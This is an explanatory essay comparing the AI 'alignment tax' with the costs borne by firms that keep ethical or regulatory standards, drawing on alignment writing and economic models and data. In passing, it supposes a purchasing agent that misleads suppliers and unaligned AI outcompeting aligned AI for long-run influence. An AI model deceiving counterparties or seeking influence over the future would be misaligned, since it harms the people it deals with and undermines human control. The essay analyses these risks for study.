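# When firms that bear ethical or regulatory costs survive against rivals that do not, and what this says about alignment taxes

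## The alignment tax and the comparison with constrained firms

Companies that sell to the same customers often work under different rules. A steel mill in one country pays to filter its smoke while a competitor abroad does not. A builder refuses to bribe the officials who award contracts, while other builders pay. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, worry about a similar disadvantage. They call an AI system *aligned* when it does what people want it to do, and many of them expect an aligned system to cost more, work a little worse or arrive later than an unaligned one. That difference is the *alignment tax*. If it is large and nobody helps to cover it, aligned systems may lose to unaligned ones. Firms have long carried costs of this sort, so their record is one of the few sources of evidence about how such contests end.

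Suppose two companies each sell an AI system for handling refund requests, built on equally capable models. One company trains its system never to invent a policy in order to close a case quickly, and has the system check each reply before sending it. Handling a request costs that company $1.10 and its rival $1.00. The alignment tax is ten cents per request, or 10%.

The alignment tax includes extra developer time, extra compute (computing power) and lost performance, according to the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish and debate. At one extreme in the entry, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between, though it could even be negative. *Legal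 Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term *alignment subsidy* for the case where a system that reliably obeys the law spares its makers and users enough liability to outweigh the cost.

### Paying the tax, shrinking it, and its kinds

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two responses. Developers and governments can pay the tax, which means holding a system back until it is aligned and accepting the expense. Or researchers can reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that are easy to align or by finding an aligned version of whatever algorithm developers already use that adds little expense. The *Alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, divides the first response into persuading individual actors to pay and helping a group coordinate so that they all pay. If the refund company is persuaded individually,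 it spends the ten cents alone, whereas under coordination its rival spends ten cents too.

The costs also fall in different places. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he led alignment work at OpenAI, sorted them into three kinds:

- A *performance tax* is any loss of ability at some task compared with the unaligned model.
- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, compute, payments to the people who rate its answers.
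- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time between having a raw trained model and having one aligned enough to release.

Leike proposed converting the performance tax into money by estimating how much extra compute the aligned model needs per run to match the unaligned model's performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, compute doubles and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten, Leike put the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30% because the model would have written one of those four answers anyway.

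According to Leike, most of the development tax does not depend on the size of the model, so it matters less as models grow more expensive to train. He worried more about the performance tax, which recurs with every task, because customers who rent access to a model can easily switch suppliers. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market.

One reply is that the tax need not fall on everything a system does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the EA Forum, works through a case in which a developer uses 100 times the normal compute on the 0.1% of actions that could end in catastrophe, and total compute rises by only about 10%. This assumes that someone can identify the dangerous actions beforehand, and Leike feared that even a 10% tax would put a developer at a disadvantage in a competitive market.

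The tax may also vary with how capable the technology is, as Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes in *Safety tax functions* (2024). Some safety problems can be solved nearly once and for all. For example, fire-resistant materials work in taller buildings too. Others, such as computer security, need continual new work. Most technologies probably mix the two, with required spending that peaks at some middle stage and a lower level that persists indefinitely. Meeting the peak requires people to coordinate for a while, but competition has time to erode the persistent spending. The persistent spending is therefore the better comparison for a firm with a permanent cost.

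### Strategy-stealing, and how a tax breaks it

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* is the standard statement of the hope that aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI. The name comes from game theory, where a player who can copy everything the opponent does cannot be at a disadvantage. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI could also do, ending up with a similar amount of influence to use as they later see fit. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry they should end up with about 99% of the influence. An aligned AI that runs a business can do the same things as an unaligned one, except that the money goes into a different account.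 Christiano granted that there is no clean argument for the assumption, but called it a plausible default. He listed eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people might not manage to build aligned AI at all.

A cost that falls on only one side removes the symmetry, and how much this matters depends on whether the cost is one-time or recurring. If the humans with aligned AI pay a single tax of a tenth of their resources, their share drops from 99% to 98.9%. If the tax instead slows their growth, so that their resources grow by 9% a year while the unaligned AI's grow by 10%, the two sides are level after roughly 500 years, and the human share keeps shrinking towards zero. If the unaligned AI's resources double every year and the humans' grow by 90%, the two sides are level after about 90 years. Nobody knows the real growth rates, and a majority that sees the trend could act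 long before the crossing point. Christiano similarly suggests that the majority might tax rivals who pull ahead by saving more.

### The cost of aiming and the cost of the aim

In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, distinguished two kinds of alignment tax, a distinction that matters for any comparison with firms. The first is the extra difficulty of pointing an AI at a goal. It may be hard to point an AI at anything reliably, or good outcomes may be harder to aim at than something easy to count, such as clicks. The second comes from the content of the goal. An AI that will not lie lacks an option that a lying competitor has, however well its makers have trained it. Carlsmith claims that technical alignment research could eliminate the first tax and leave the second untouched, and that refusing to lie is only one of several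 such handicaps.

The cost of pollution controls resembles the aiming cost in that research can lower both. A steelmaker that puts a filter on its chimney has the same goal as its rivals, which is to sell steel, and the filter lets it do so with less harm. Better engineering can make the filter cheaper, perhaps even profitable if it recovers something the steelmaker can sell. The parallel is loose, since the steelmaker already knows how to direct its own production and the AI developer may not.

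A refusal to bribe resembles the content cost. A builder that will not pay an official loses the contract itself, and no invention can recover it. How much the builder loses depends on what other builders do and how many officials ask for money. Christiano's second response, shrinking the tax through better methods, can therefore help the mill a lot but does little for the builder, which must bear the loss unless the rules change for everyone.

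Carlsmith distinguishes two further situations. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and an agreement they can trust would leave each of them better off. Many contests over standards are similar, as when two developers would both rather test for longer but each fears that the other will release first. Coordination can in principle help there. In the second situation, a competitor is content with the unrestrained contest, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement and coordination does not help. A company facing such a rival needs someone with the power to compel that rival, or some advantage that the rival lacks.

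### Developers, agents and the long run

"Aligned AI competes with unaligned AI" can mean at least three things, and the experience of firms fits them unequally well.

The comparison with constrained firms fits best between developers, the companies that train and sell models. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, each competitor divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which decides how it ranks against the others. Ordinary firms face the same kind of tradeoff, but rarely with so bad a possible outcome. The tradeoff is harsher in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts normal product development, where safety testing causes a delay or at worst the loss of the investment and some reputation, with a race to build artificial general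 intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). In that race, the alignment tax reduces the speed that each competitor is trying to maximize.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also compete with each other. Suppose one of two purchasing agents will mislead suppliers to get a better price. Businesses will keep and copy the agent that saves them more money, so the honest type can disappear without any agent going bankrupt. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a selection process of this kind. Selection favors full alignment when *rB* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the cost of alignment, *B* is the reward that humans give, and *r* is a factor that falls as humans target the reward less accurately. The condition applies directly to firms, since a premium for clean steel doesn't help a clean mill if buyers cannot tell which steel is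 clean.

Christiano and Carlsmith worry most about long-run competition for influence over the future, to which market share is only one route. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant keeps less because it leaves a share to humans, so a population of aligned variants can resist invasion only if the expected penalty for misaligned ones is at least as large as that share. The alignment tax here is the share left to humans, which makes it a content cost. The result follows quickly from the assumption that growth depends only on the resources kept. Similarly, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that do not put power first tend to lose influence to those that do, and that this could end in catastrophe even when the AI systems are aligned.

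Which of Leike's taxes matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020) compared scenarios in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. If one AI project improves so rapidly that it gains a decisive lead, being early matters far more than cost or performance, and a project 100 days behind loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI agents take over the economy gradually across decades, delay hardly matters, while cost and performance decide which designs spread. Kokotajlo also noted that small differences have time to add up in a slow contest, and that the gains from cutting ethical corners might be small enough to matter only under very intense competition. The evidence on firms applies to the gradual scenario and is of little use for the rapid one.

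### Margins, pass-through and the three outcomes

A *constrained firm* bears a cost to meet an ethical or legal standard, and at least one competitor, its *unconstrained rival*, does not bear that cost. The firm's *compliance cost* is what it spends or gives up to meet the standard, such as the mill's filter, the builder's lost contract or the refund company's ten cents. Its *margin* is the part of the price left after costs, and the compliance cost reduces that margin unless someone else pays for it.

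Suppose both refund companies charge $1.25 per request. The unconstrained rival makes 25 cents on each request and the constrained firm makes 15, so both can stay in business. If the constrained firm raises its price by four cents, it passes 40% of its ten-cent extra cost on to buyers, a share called its *pass-through*. It then earns more on each request but probably loses some customers. If the rival instead cuts its price to $1.08, it still makes eight cents per request, while the constrained firm loses two cents on every request for which it matches that price.

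How much of a cost a firm can pass on to customers depends heavily on whether its rivals bear the cost too. This was one of the main findings of RBB Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the research for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. In an intensely competitive market, firms pass on nearly all of a shared cost because competition has already made their margins too thin to absorb much of it, as the UK government's *Appendix 7.2* on cost pass-through explains. If competitors escape the cost, a firm in the same market may pass on only part of it, or none, to stay competitive, according to *If you don’t know, you can pass* by the economics consultancy Oxera. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues developed a method to separate the pass-through rates for firm-specific and industry-wide costs, and applied it to the office-supply chain Staples.

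Fierce competition therefore does the most harm to a firm that keeps a standard alone, and fairly little when the whole industry keeps it. Leike reached the same conclusion about AI, writing that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards.

Pass-through works best for costs that rise with each unit sold, including the performance tax. A development tax is mostly a lump sum, so its cost per request depends on volume. $50 million of alignment work comes to five cents per request over a billion requests, but over a hundred million it comes to fifty cents, which is far more than the refund company's margin.

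A constrained firm under pressure can leave the market, stay and drop the standard, or survive with the standard intact. The first two outcomes are very different for the owners, many of whom would rather remove a mill's pollution filter than close the mill, but almost the same for the people living downwind. The same is true in AI, where a developer may close or may keep selling a system with weaker safeguards. Anyone who counts only the surviving companies will count the second developer as a success.

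## When a higher cost drives a firm out of the market

The classic argument that a constrained firm must lose does not depend on what its owners want. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whether the result came from skill, good intentions or luck. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Anyone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic, even though no traveler changes course. If the gasoline moves to another road, the traffic moves too. Likewise, if officials award contracts only to builders who bribe them, the surviving builders will be the ones who bribe, even if none of them ever worked out that bribery was profitable.

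Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion from the idea in 1953, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of later research. He took natural selection among firms as a reason to assume that firms maximize profits. Taken strictly, this means a firm cannot survive if it carries a voluntary cost and gets nothing back. In Alchian's version it can, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. A mill that spends $3 a tonne on filtering its smoke can outlast mills that waste $5 a tonne through bad scheduling. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that active competition removes this kind of slack in the long run, leaving only firms that perform close to the best possible level.

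According to Blume and Easley, losses remove a firm when it runs through its retained earnings or investors stop supplying capital. Neither is certain to happen, since an owner or donor who cares about the standard may keep funding the firm. Maximizing expected profit doesn't make a firm the most likely to survive, either. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms that do so pay out so much in dividends that a run of bad years can bankrupt them. In earlier work, Blume and Easley also note that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones, because prices shift as some firms grow and others shrink.

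Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So the survival of one company that has kept a costly standard for a century is weak evidence that firms can bear the cost, unless we know how many similar companies started.

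### A gap of three dollars

Suppose one mill makes steel for $100 a tonne and another for $103 because it filters its emissions, and both add a markup of $10. If the steel is identical and buyers know both prices, everyone buys from the cheaper mill at $110 and the clean mill sells nothing.

Most buyers also consider things besides price, such as whether a supplier is nearby, delivers on time, or has always had the account. Economists often model such buyers with a *logit rule*, under which the more expensive seller's share of sales declines smoothly as the price gap grows. With two sellers, that share is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* × gap)), where *b* measures how sensitive buyers are to each dollar of the gap. The clean mill keeps about 43% of sales at *b* = 0.1 and about 5% at *b* = 1.

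Out of 1,000 tonnes, the clean mill earns about $4,260 above its unit costs in the market with relaxed buyers and about $470 in the market with price-sensitive buyers. If rent and other overheads come to $2,000, it can survive the $3 handicap only in the first market. The mill could instead take the $3 out of its markup and match the rival's price, which would earn it $3,500 on half the sales. That is less than it earns by charging relaxed buyers more, but far more than it earns by charging sensitive buyers more, at least until the rival cuts its price too, as the refund company's rival could. If the gap lasts, the cheaper mill can reinvest its extra profit each year in lower costs or more capacity, so a small difference can compound.

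### Standards that fall before firms do

Most owners who can drop a costly standard do so before it bankrupts them. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition spreads conduct which the public blames on greed, even if owners have not become greedier. He assumed that owners value behaving well but treat it as a *normal good*, something people buy more of when they are richer. If one shoe factory starts hiring children, its costs fall and it cuts its prices, so the owner of a competing factory earns less. Being poorer, she is less willing to pay for an adult workforce. If her margins were already thin, she has to choose between hiring children and closing.

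His account of corruption shows which violations spread like this. An official who takes a bribe to overlook a tariff lowers the importer's costs, so honest importers lose business. An official who demands extra money for a permit that the firm is entitled to anyway raises its costs, and the firm has reason to complain to the police. Shleifer called these corruption with and without theft, and expected competition between firms to spread only corruption with theft. (Both kinds are common in practice, he suggested, partly because officials in some countries have to buy their posts and then recover the price.)

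Shleifer doubted that persuasion would help much, except where firms have money to spare. Protesters can influence Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, but a subcontractor with no such profit cannot afford to do what they ask. He was optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct. But a firm with no money to spare may not survive long enough to benefit, as he himself said of firms that refuse to manipulate their earnings. The paper is a short argument from five examples, and Shleifer did not measure how much competition contributed to the spread of unethical conduct.

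### Why tougher competition may leave standards alone

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) presents a model in which more competitors do not mean worse conduct, at least while three assumptions hold. People who sell something harmful often defend themselves with the *replacement logic* that if they refuse the trade, someone else will make it, which seems to imply that competition does worsen conduct.

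Each seller in the model chooses a price *p* and a standard of conduct *a*, where a higher *a* is better for society. Four quantities determine the choice of *a*:

- *W*(*a*) is the benefit to society from each unit sold at that standard.
- *α* is the weight the seller gives to that benefit relative to its own profit.
- *c*(*a*) is the cost of making one unit at that standard.
- *φ*(*a*) is what the standard costs the buyer, in money. It falls as *a* rises if buyers like good conduct, and rises with *a* if they gain from bad conduct, as a corrupt official does.

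Buyers compare sellers by the *net price*, *p* + *φ*(*a*). Suppose a seller raises its standard a little and adjusts its price so that the net price stays where it was. No buyer has a reason to switch, so sales do not change. On every unit, the seller has given up some money through its costs and its price, and gained something it cares about. The best standard is the one at which a further small step would gain exactly as much as it loses:

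*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

The primes mark the effect of a small increase in *a*. The number of units sold multiplies both sides of the seller's calculation, so it cancels, and the choice of standard doesn't depend on the demand curve. A seller with one rival therefore chooses the same standard as a seller with fifty.

When buyers become more willing to leave an ordinary seller, the seller loses more customers through good conduct that they dislike. But competition also cuts the profit on each customer, so losing one matters less. In this model the two effects cancel exactly.

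Simple functions make it possible to calculate the standard. Let *W* = 2√*a*, *c* = *c*₀ + *ka* and *φ* = *fa*, so that each step in conduct adds *k* to the seller's unit cost and *f* to the buyer's. The condition becomes *α*/√*a* = *k* + *f*, which gives

*a** = (*α*/(*k* + *f*))²

For the clean mill, *a* is the kilos of soot kept out of the air per tonne of steel. If *c*₀ = $100, each kilo costs $0.75 to remove (*k* = 0.75), buyers don't care either way (*f* = 0) and *α* = 1.5, the mill removes 4 kilos and has unit costs of $103. An owner with *α* = 0 removes none and has unit costs of $100. These are the two mills in the price example. If buyers would pay 25 cents more per tonne for each kilo removed, *f* would be −0.25 and the mill would remove 9 kilos. If they instead lost 75 cents per kilo, it would remove 1. Better filters lower *k* but don't change *f*, the part of the cost that a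 builder who won't bribe can't avoid.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they assume that *α*, how much an owner cares about good conduct at the margin, stays the same however little the owner earns. Shleifer assumes that a poorer owner cares less. Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption suits a large company with many shareholders better than a family workshop, for which Shleifer's is more plausible.

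The three assumptions can also be challenged. The first is that a seller's concern about harm is proportional to its output. Dewatripont and Tirole find that if a seller instead objects to the act itself, however often it occurs, its standard falls when competition expands its sales, because more money is at stake, and rises when new entrants divide a fixed market into smaller shares. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, reaches the related conclusion that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma draws an emotional response, or if firms react to new entrants by moving into niches.

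The second assumption is constant returns, meaning that the cost of better conduct grows in proportion to output, as the running cost of a filter does. The general formula divides the seller's marginal cost of better conduct by the number of units it sells. If the cost is instead a lump sum, as most of the development tax is, a seller with few units to spread it over will choose a lower standard, so competition that splits the market into smaller firms will lower standards.

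The third is that prices are flexible, and much more depends on it.

### Fixed prices and thin margins

Where a regulator sets the price, sellers can attract buyers only through their conduct. Consider doctors who charge an official fee and whose patients want sick notes they don't deserve. The condition for the best standard now has an extra factor:

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *ηL* × *φ*′(*a*)

Here *η* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%, and *L* is the margin as a fraction of the price. When sellers set their own prices, *ηL* always equals 1, so it does not appear in the original condition. With a fixed fee, it can take any value. Suppose honesty loses the doctor patients but has no other cost (*k* = 0), with *f* = 0.75 and *α* = 1.5. At *ηL* = 1, the doctor's strictness is 4. In the simple linear version of the model, doubling the number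 of doctors at the same fee doubles *ηL*, and strictness drops to 1. A higher fee also lowers strictness, because each patient is then worth more. If patients preferred strict doctors, more competition and higher fees would both raise strictness.

Prices also stop being flexible when a firm reaches its *break-even constraint*, the point at which any lower price means selling at a loss. Very ethical firms can reach this point because their owners would accept a loss to replace a dirtier rival's sales. At *α* = 1.5 and 4 kilos of soot, the owner of the clean mill values each tonne she sells in place of the dirty mill's at $6 on top of the money she receives, so she would willingly lose a few dollars on it.

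If both mills now set the prices that suit them best and buyers have a price sensitivity of 0.1, she charges about $118 a tonne against costs of $103, so she can stay in business with the filter at 4 kilos. At a sensitivity of 1, she would like to charge about $100.50, losing $2.50 on every tonne. If nobody will fund that loss, the best she can do is sell at cost and turn the filter down to about 1.7 kilos. At a sensitivity of 10, she has to turn it down to about 0.17 kilos, close to the rival's zero. This calculation leaves out overheads, which would force her to cut back at lower price sensitivities.

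Dewatripont and Tirole prove that, in markets where buyers gain from bad conduct, every supplier's standard, even a nonprofit's, converges on the one the least ethical profit-seeking supplier would choose as competition becomes intense. They call this a race to the supplier ethical bottom. That standard can still be above zero, because workers who accept lower pay at a decent firm, and investors who accept lower returns, reduce *c*′ for every supplier they deal with. Their influence persists however intense the competition.

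Competition erodes a more ethical firm's extra standard even when buyers value good conduct, according to Ponthière and Stevens (2024) in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*. They add the break-even constraint to the model and find that it divides the firm's own ethical concern by 1 + *γ*, where *γ* measures how tightly the constraint binds. In their numerical example, all buyers value good conduct, one firm also cares about it, and the other cares only about profit. With comfortable margins, the caring firm chooses a standard of 1.75. As competition tightens, its standard falls to 1.57, 1.34 and then 1.11, while the indifferent firm stays at 1, the standard buyers will pay for.

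Dewatripont and Tirole present their main result as a strong warning against blaming competition for bad conduct. Ponthière and Stevens think the exception to it covers nearly all cases in real economies. The critics are more convincing about constrained firms, because the result applies only while a firm's margin is comfortable, and firms in danger of closing don't have comfortable margins. That doesn't justify the usual remedy of weakening competition. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather keep ethical suppliers apart from intense for-profit rivals or change the profit-seekers' incentives. They also say the theory needs more empirical work.

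### When buyers see only the industry

So far, buyers have known exactly how each seller behaves. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) keep almost all of the model but assume that buyers know only the industry's average conduct. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one case where a single company's misconduct damaged a whole sector's reputation, and they argue that buyers tend to dismiss one firm's claims to be better as greenwashing.

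If there are *n* firms and one of them improves, the average moves by only 1/*n* of the improvement. So the firm can raise its price by only 1/*n* of what buyers would be willing to pay, while bearing the whole cost itself:

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)/*n*

Good conduct has become a public good within the industry, and each firm contributes less as the number of firms grows. With the mill's figures (*k* = 0.75 and *α* = 1.5), the standard that each firm chooses is:

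| Number of firms | Buyers pay extra for good conduct (*f* = −0.25) | Buyers gain from bad conduct (*f* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Very many | 4 | 4 |

Under the original condition, each column would stay at its top value. More competitors therefore lower standards where buyers care, and raise them where buyers gain from the violation, since a firm that commits it can no longer collect the full reward. Both columns end at 4, the standard the firm would choose if its buyers were indifferent. In this model, competition removes the influence of customers but not of the owner's ethics.

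Dewatripont and Tirole had also considered poorly informed buyers, and found that competition still made no difference. In their model, a scandal exposes a firm's true conduct with some fixed probability, which reduces buyers' influence by the same proportion however many firms there are. The two papers differ on whether firms become harder to tell apart as the industry grows. That seems likely for subcontracted clothing and much less likely for a handful of famous brands, but neither paper measures it.

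Baland and Ferroni mention two things that weaken the effect they describe. If firms own shares in each other, each recovers part of what its good conduct earns for its rivals, and the standard rises back to the monopolist's as the shareholdings approach full common ownership. Labels such as fair-trade marks work more directly, because they let buyers tell one firm from another. In the table's left-hand column, a mill whose label buyers trust would choose 9 however many competitors it had, provided it could still cover its costs.

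## How large compliance costs are, and how they change over time

The clean mill's filter costs $3 on a tonne that sells for $113, or about 2.7% of the price. Most real factories spend much less than that on pollution control. The U.S. Census Bureau surveyed about 20,000 American plants for *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures: 2005* and estimated that manufacturers' running costs for pollution control totaled $20.7 billion, or 0.44% of the value of the goods they shipped. Makers of chemicals, petroleum and coal products, primary metals and paper shipped 31% of the goods and bore 63% of the cost, but even they spent only 0.8% to 1.1% of their sales. The clean mill's burden is closer to that of the ten highest-cost industries, which average about 3% according to the World Resources Institute's *Relative Annual Costs and Expenditures for U.S. Manufacturing (2005)*.

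These figures come from plants' own reports of their spending. About three-quarters of the plants answered, and the Bureau left out clothing makers and plants with fewer than 20 employees. The cost of a chimney filter is easy to report because the filter only controls pollution, but a plant that rebuilds its furnace to burn cleaner and use less fuel has to guess how much of the bill counts as pollution control. Such process changes grew from 17% of factories' capital spending on air pollution control in 1973 to 48% in 1994, so the figures came to depend more on guesses. The Bureau dropped the survey after 1994 for lack of money, according to *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (2014), and the 1999 version used such different definitions that it is hard to compare with the others.

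Compliance costs look much larger as a share of investment than as a share of sales. Plants spent another $5.9 billion on new pollution control equipment in 2005, which was 4.6% of their total investment that year. For petroleum and coal products the share was 16%, and most of that equipment produced nothing the plants could sell. Running costs were only 0.8% of sales, which a refinery's customers would barely notice.

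### Lost output

Managers can report what they paid for a pollution scrubber more easily than what the plant would have produced without it. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) measures the effect on production using *total factor productivity*, the amount a plant produces from a given quantity of labor, equipment and materials. A scrubber counts as equipment but adds nothing to output, so it lowers productivity.

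Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators decide every year whether each county meets national limits for each of four pollutants. In a county that fails, plants that emit the pollutant face stricter rules. For example, a new or expanding plant must reach the lowest achievable emission rate regardless of cost, and must offset its emissions with cuts from an existing source in the same county. Greenstone and his co-authors could therefore compare polluting plants with cleaner plants in the same county, and follow the same plant as its county's status changed. They had nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of plants from 1972 to 1993.

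Surviving polluting plants in counties that failed to meet Clean Air Act limits produced 2.6% less from the same inputs. The true loss was probably larger. The data recorded revenue instead of quantities, so plants that raised prices to cover the cost looked more productive than they were. Roughly correcting for this brings the loss to 4.0%. The plants that suffered most had also closed and dropped out of the data, and a rough correction for that adds another 0.7 or 0.8 points. The corrected loss is 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars. This estimate leaves out any costs to plants in counties that met the limits, as well as the benefits of cleaner air.

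The effect varied widely between industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity and makers of nonferrous metals about 6%, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. For several other industries, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

These losses are several times the 1% or so that the dirtiest industries reported spending in 2005. Some of the gap is expected, because the two figures cover different years and Greenstone and his co-authors looked only at plants under the strictest rules. Some of it probably comes from unreported costs, such as a plant postponing an expansion because the permit took too long.

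Few plants closed because of the strict rules. In an average year 3.7% of plants shut down, and strict rules raised the rate for polluting plants by 0.4 percentage points. Low productivity was a much greater risk. Among the least productive tenth of plants in each industry, 9.2% closed each year, almost three times the rate among the rest. This fits Alchian's version of natural selection, in which a well-run plant can survive a cost that would close a wasteful one.

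The study also covers ready-mixed concrete. Concrete is expensive to transport, so plants compete mainly with their neighbors, which are usually under the same rules. In failing counties, concrete plants produced about 3.3% less from the same inputs, though this estimate is imprecise, and charged 2.7% more. On those figures, they passed roughly four-fifths of the cost on to buyers. Across manufacturing as a whole, prices rose by only about 0.35% for each 1% fall in an industry's productivity, probably in part because much of what factories make can be shipped from places with weaker rules.

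### Staff time and data

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates what firms spend on labor to comply with all US regulation, not just pollution rules. It uses official descriptions of each occupation's tasks to work out how much of each job consists of complying with government rules, then combines this with records of which occupations each workplace employs and what it pays them. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly compliance is defined. The total for the whole economy was $239 billion in 2014.

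This approach does not depend on managers' guesses, but it covers only a firm's own employees. Leaving out outside lawyers and accountants matters little, since outside advisers make up 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, according to industry surveys cited in the Cato Institute's brief on the paper. The approach also leaves out products never launched and sales given up, which could be much larger. For example, a builder who refuses to pay bribes loses contracts without hiring anyone, so the cost of his refusal would not appear.

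The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, shows how a large increase in the price of one input can add very little to a firm's total costs. The regulation requires firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it, and delete it on request. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared EU firms with similar US firms, using seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. Two years after the regulation took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the US trend.

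The economists estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive on average, and 28% more expensive for software firms, for firms to cut back in that way. But firms spend far more on computing than on storing data, so the combined cost of data and computing rose by only 5.3% for software firms. Data and computing make up about 12% of a software firm's costs, so its total costs rose by about 0.6%. The increase was 0.16% for service firms and 0.08% for manufacturers.

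The method depends on strong assumptions, above all that EU and US firms' use of computing would have followed the same trend without the regulation. It also leaves out multinationals and all fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer or a one-time rewrite of a company's systems.

### Fixed costs and firm size

Fixed costs are the main reason a rule can favor large firms. Surveys that Demirer and his co-authors cite put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If the smaller business sells $50 million a year, the larger one sells $20 billion, and both earn 10% on sales, compliance would take 34% of one year's profit at the smaller firm and 3.5% at the larger one.

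Costs that rise with use can favor large firms too. The GDPR raised the cost of data by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms in Demirer and colleagues' sample and by 14% for the largest fifth, perhaps because larger firms have better resources for compliance. Earlier studies they review found that online advertising became more concentrated after the regulation and that some apps left the market.

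In the journal version of the wage-bill paper, though, Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of wages going to compliance rises with firm size at first and then falls. Firms with about 500 employees spend a share 47% greater than the smallest firms do. This is probably because many rules exempt small firms, so a growing company takes on new obligations faster than it gains sales to spread their cost over. Beyond some size, the company has enough sales to spread the fixed cost over, and the share falls.

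An exemption creates rivals that can legally avoid a rule's costs, and firms try to stay exempt. In France, companies that reached 50 employees took on new obligations, including setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that many French firms stop growing just short of that threshold. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rises, firms in that range also increase innovation less than others do, since growth would push them over the threshold. The paper estimates that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. The economy-wide figure is the least certain because it depends on a model of growth to extend the results beyond firms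 near the threshold.

### Small against sales, large against profit

In the average American factory, materials take 54 cents of each dollar of sales, labor 16 cents and energy 2 cents. The other 28 cents must cover equipment, rent, purchased services and taxes, and what remains is profit. Manufacturers' profits vary widely between industries and years, but are commonly 5% to 10% of sales. The table converts each estimate to a share of sales, and then to a share of profit at each end of that range.

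| Cost | As measured | Share of sales | Share of profit at a 5% margin | Share of profit at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution control, all US manufacturers | 0.44% of sales | 0.44% | 9% | 4% |
| Pollution control, primary metals | 1.1% of sales | 1.1% | 23% | 11% |
| Pollution control, ten highest-cost industries | 3% of sales | 3% | 60% | 30% |
| Clean Air Act, polluting plants in failing counties | 2.6–4.8% of output | 2.6–4.8% | 52–96% | 26–48% |
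| Compliance staff, US firms | 1.34–3.33% of wages | 0.2–0.5% | 4–11% | 2–5% |
| GDPR, software firms | 0.62% of variable cost | 0.6% | 12% | 6% |
| GDPR, manufacturers | 0.08% of variable cost | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| French rules at 50 employees | 2.5% of profit | 0.1–0.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The conversions are rough. They assume that wages are 16% of sales, as in the average factory, that variable costs equal sales, and that the firm absorbs the whole cost. Software companies often have profit margins above 10%, so the GDPR probably took a smaller share of their profit than the table shows.

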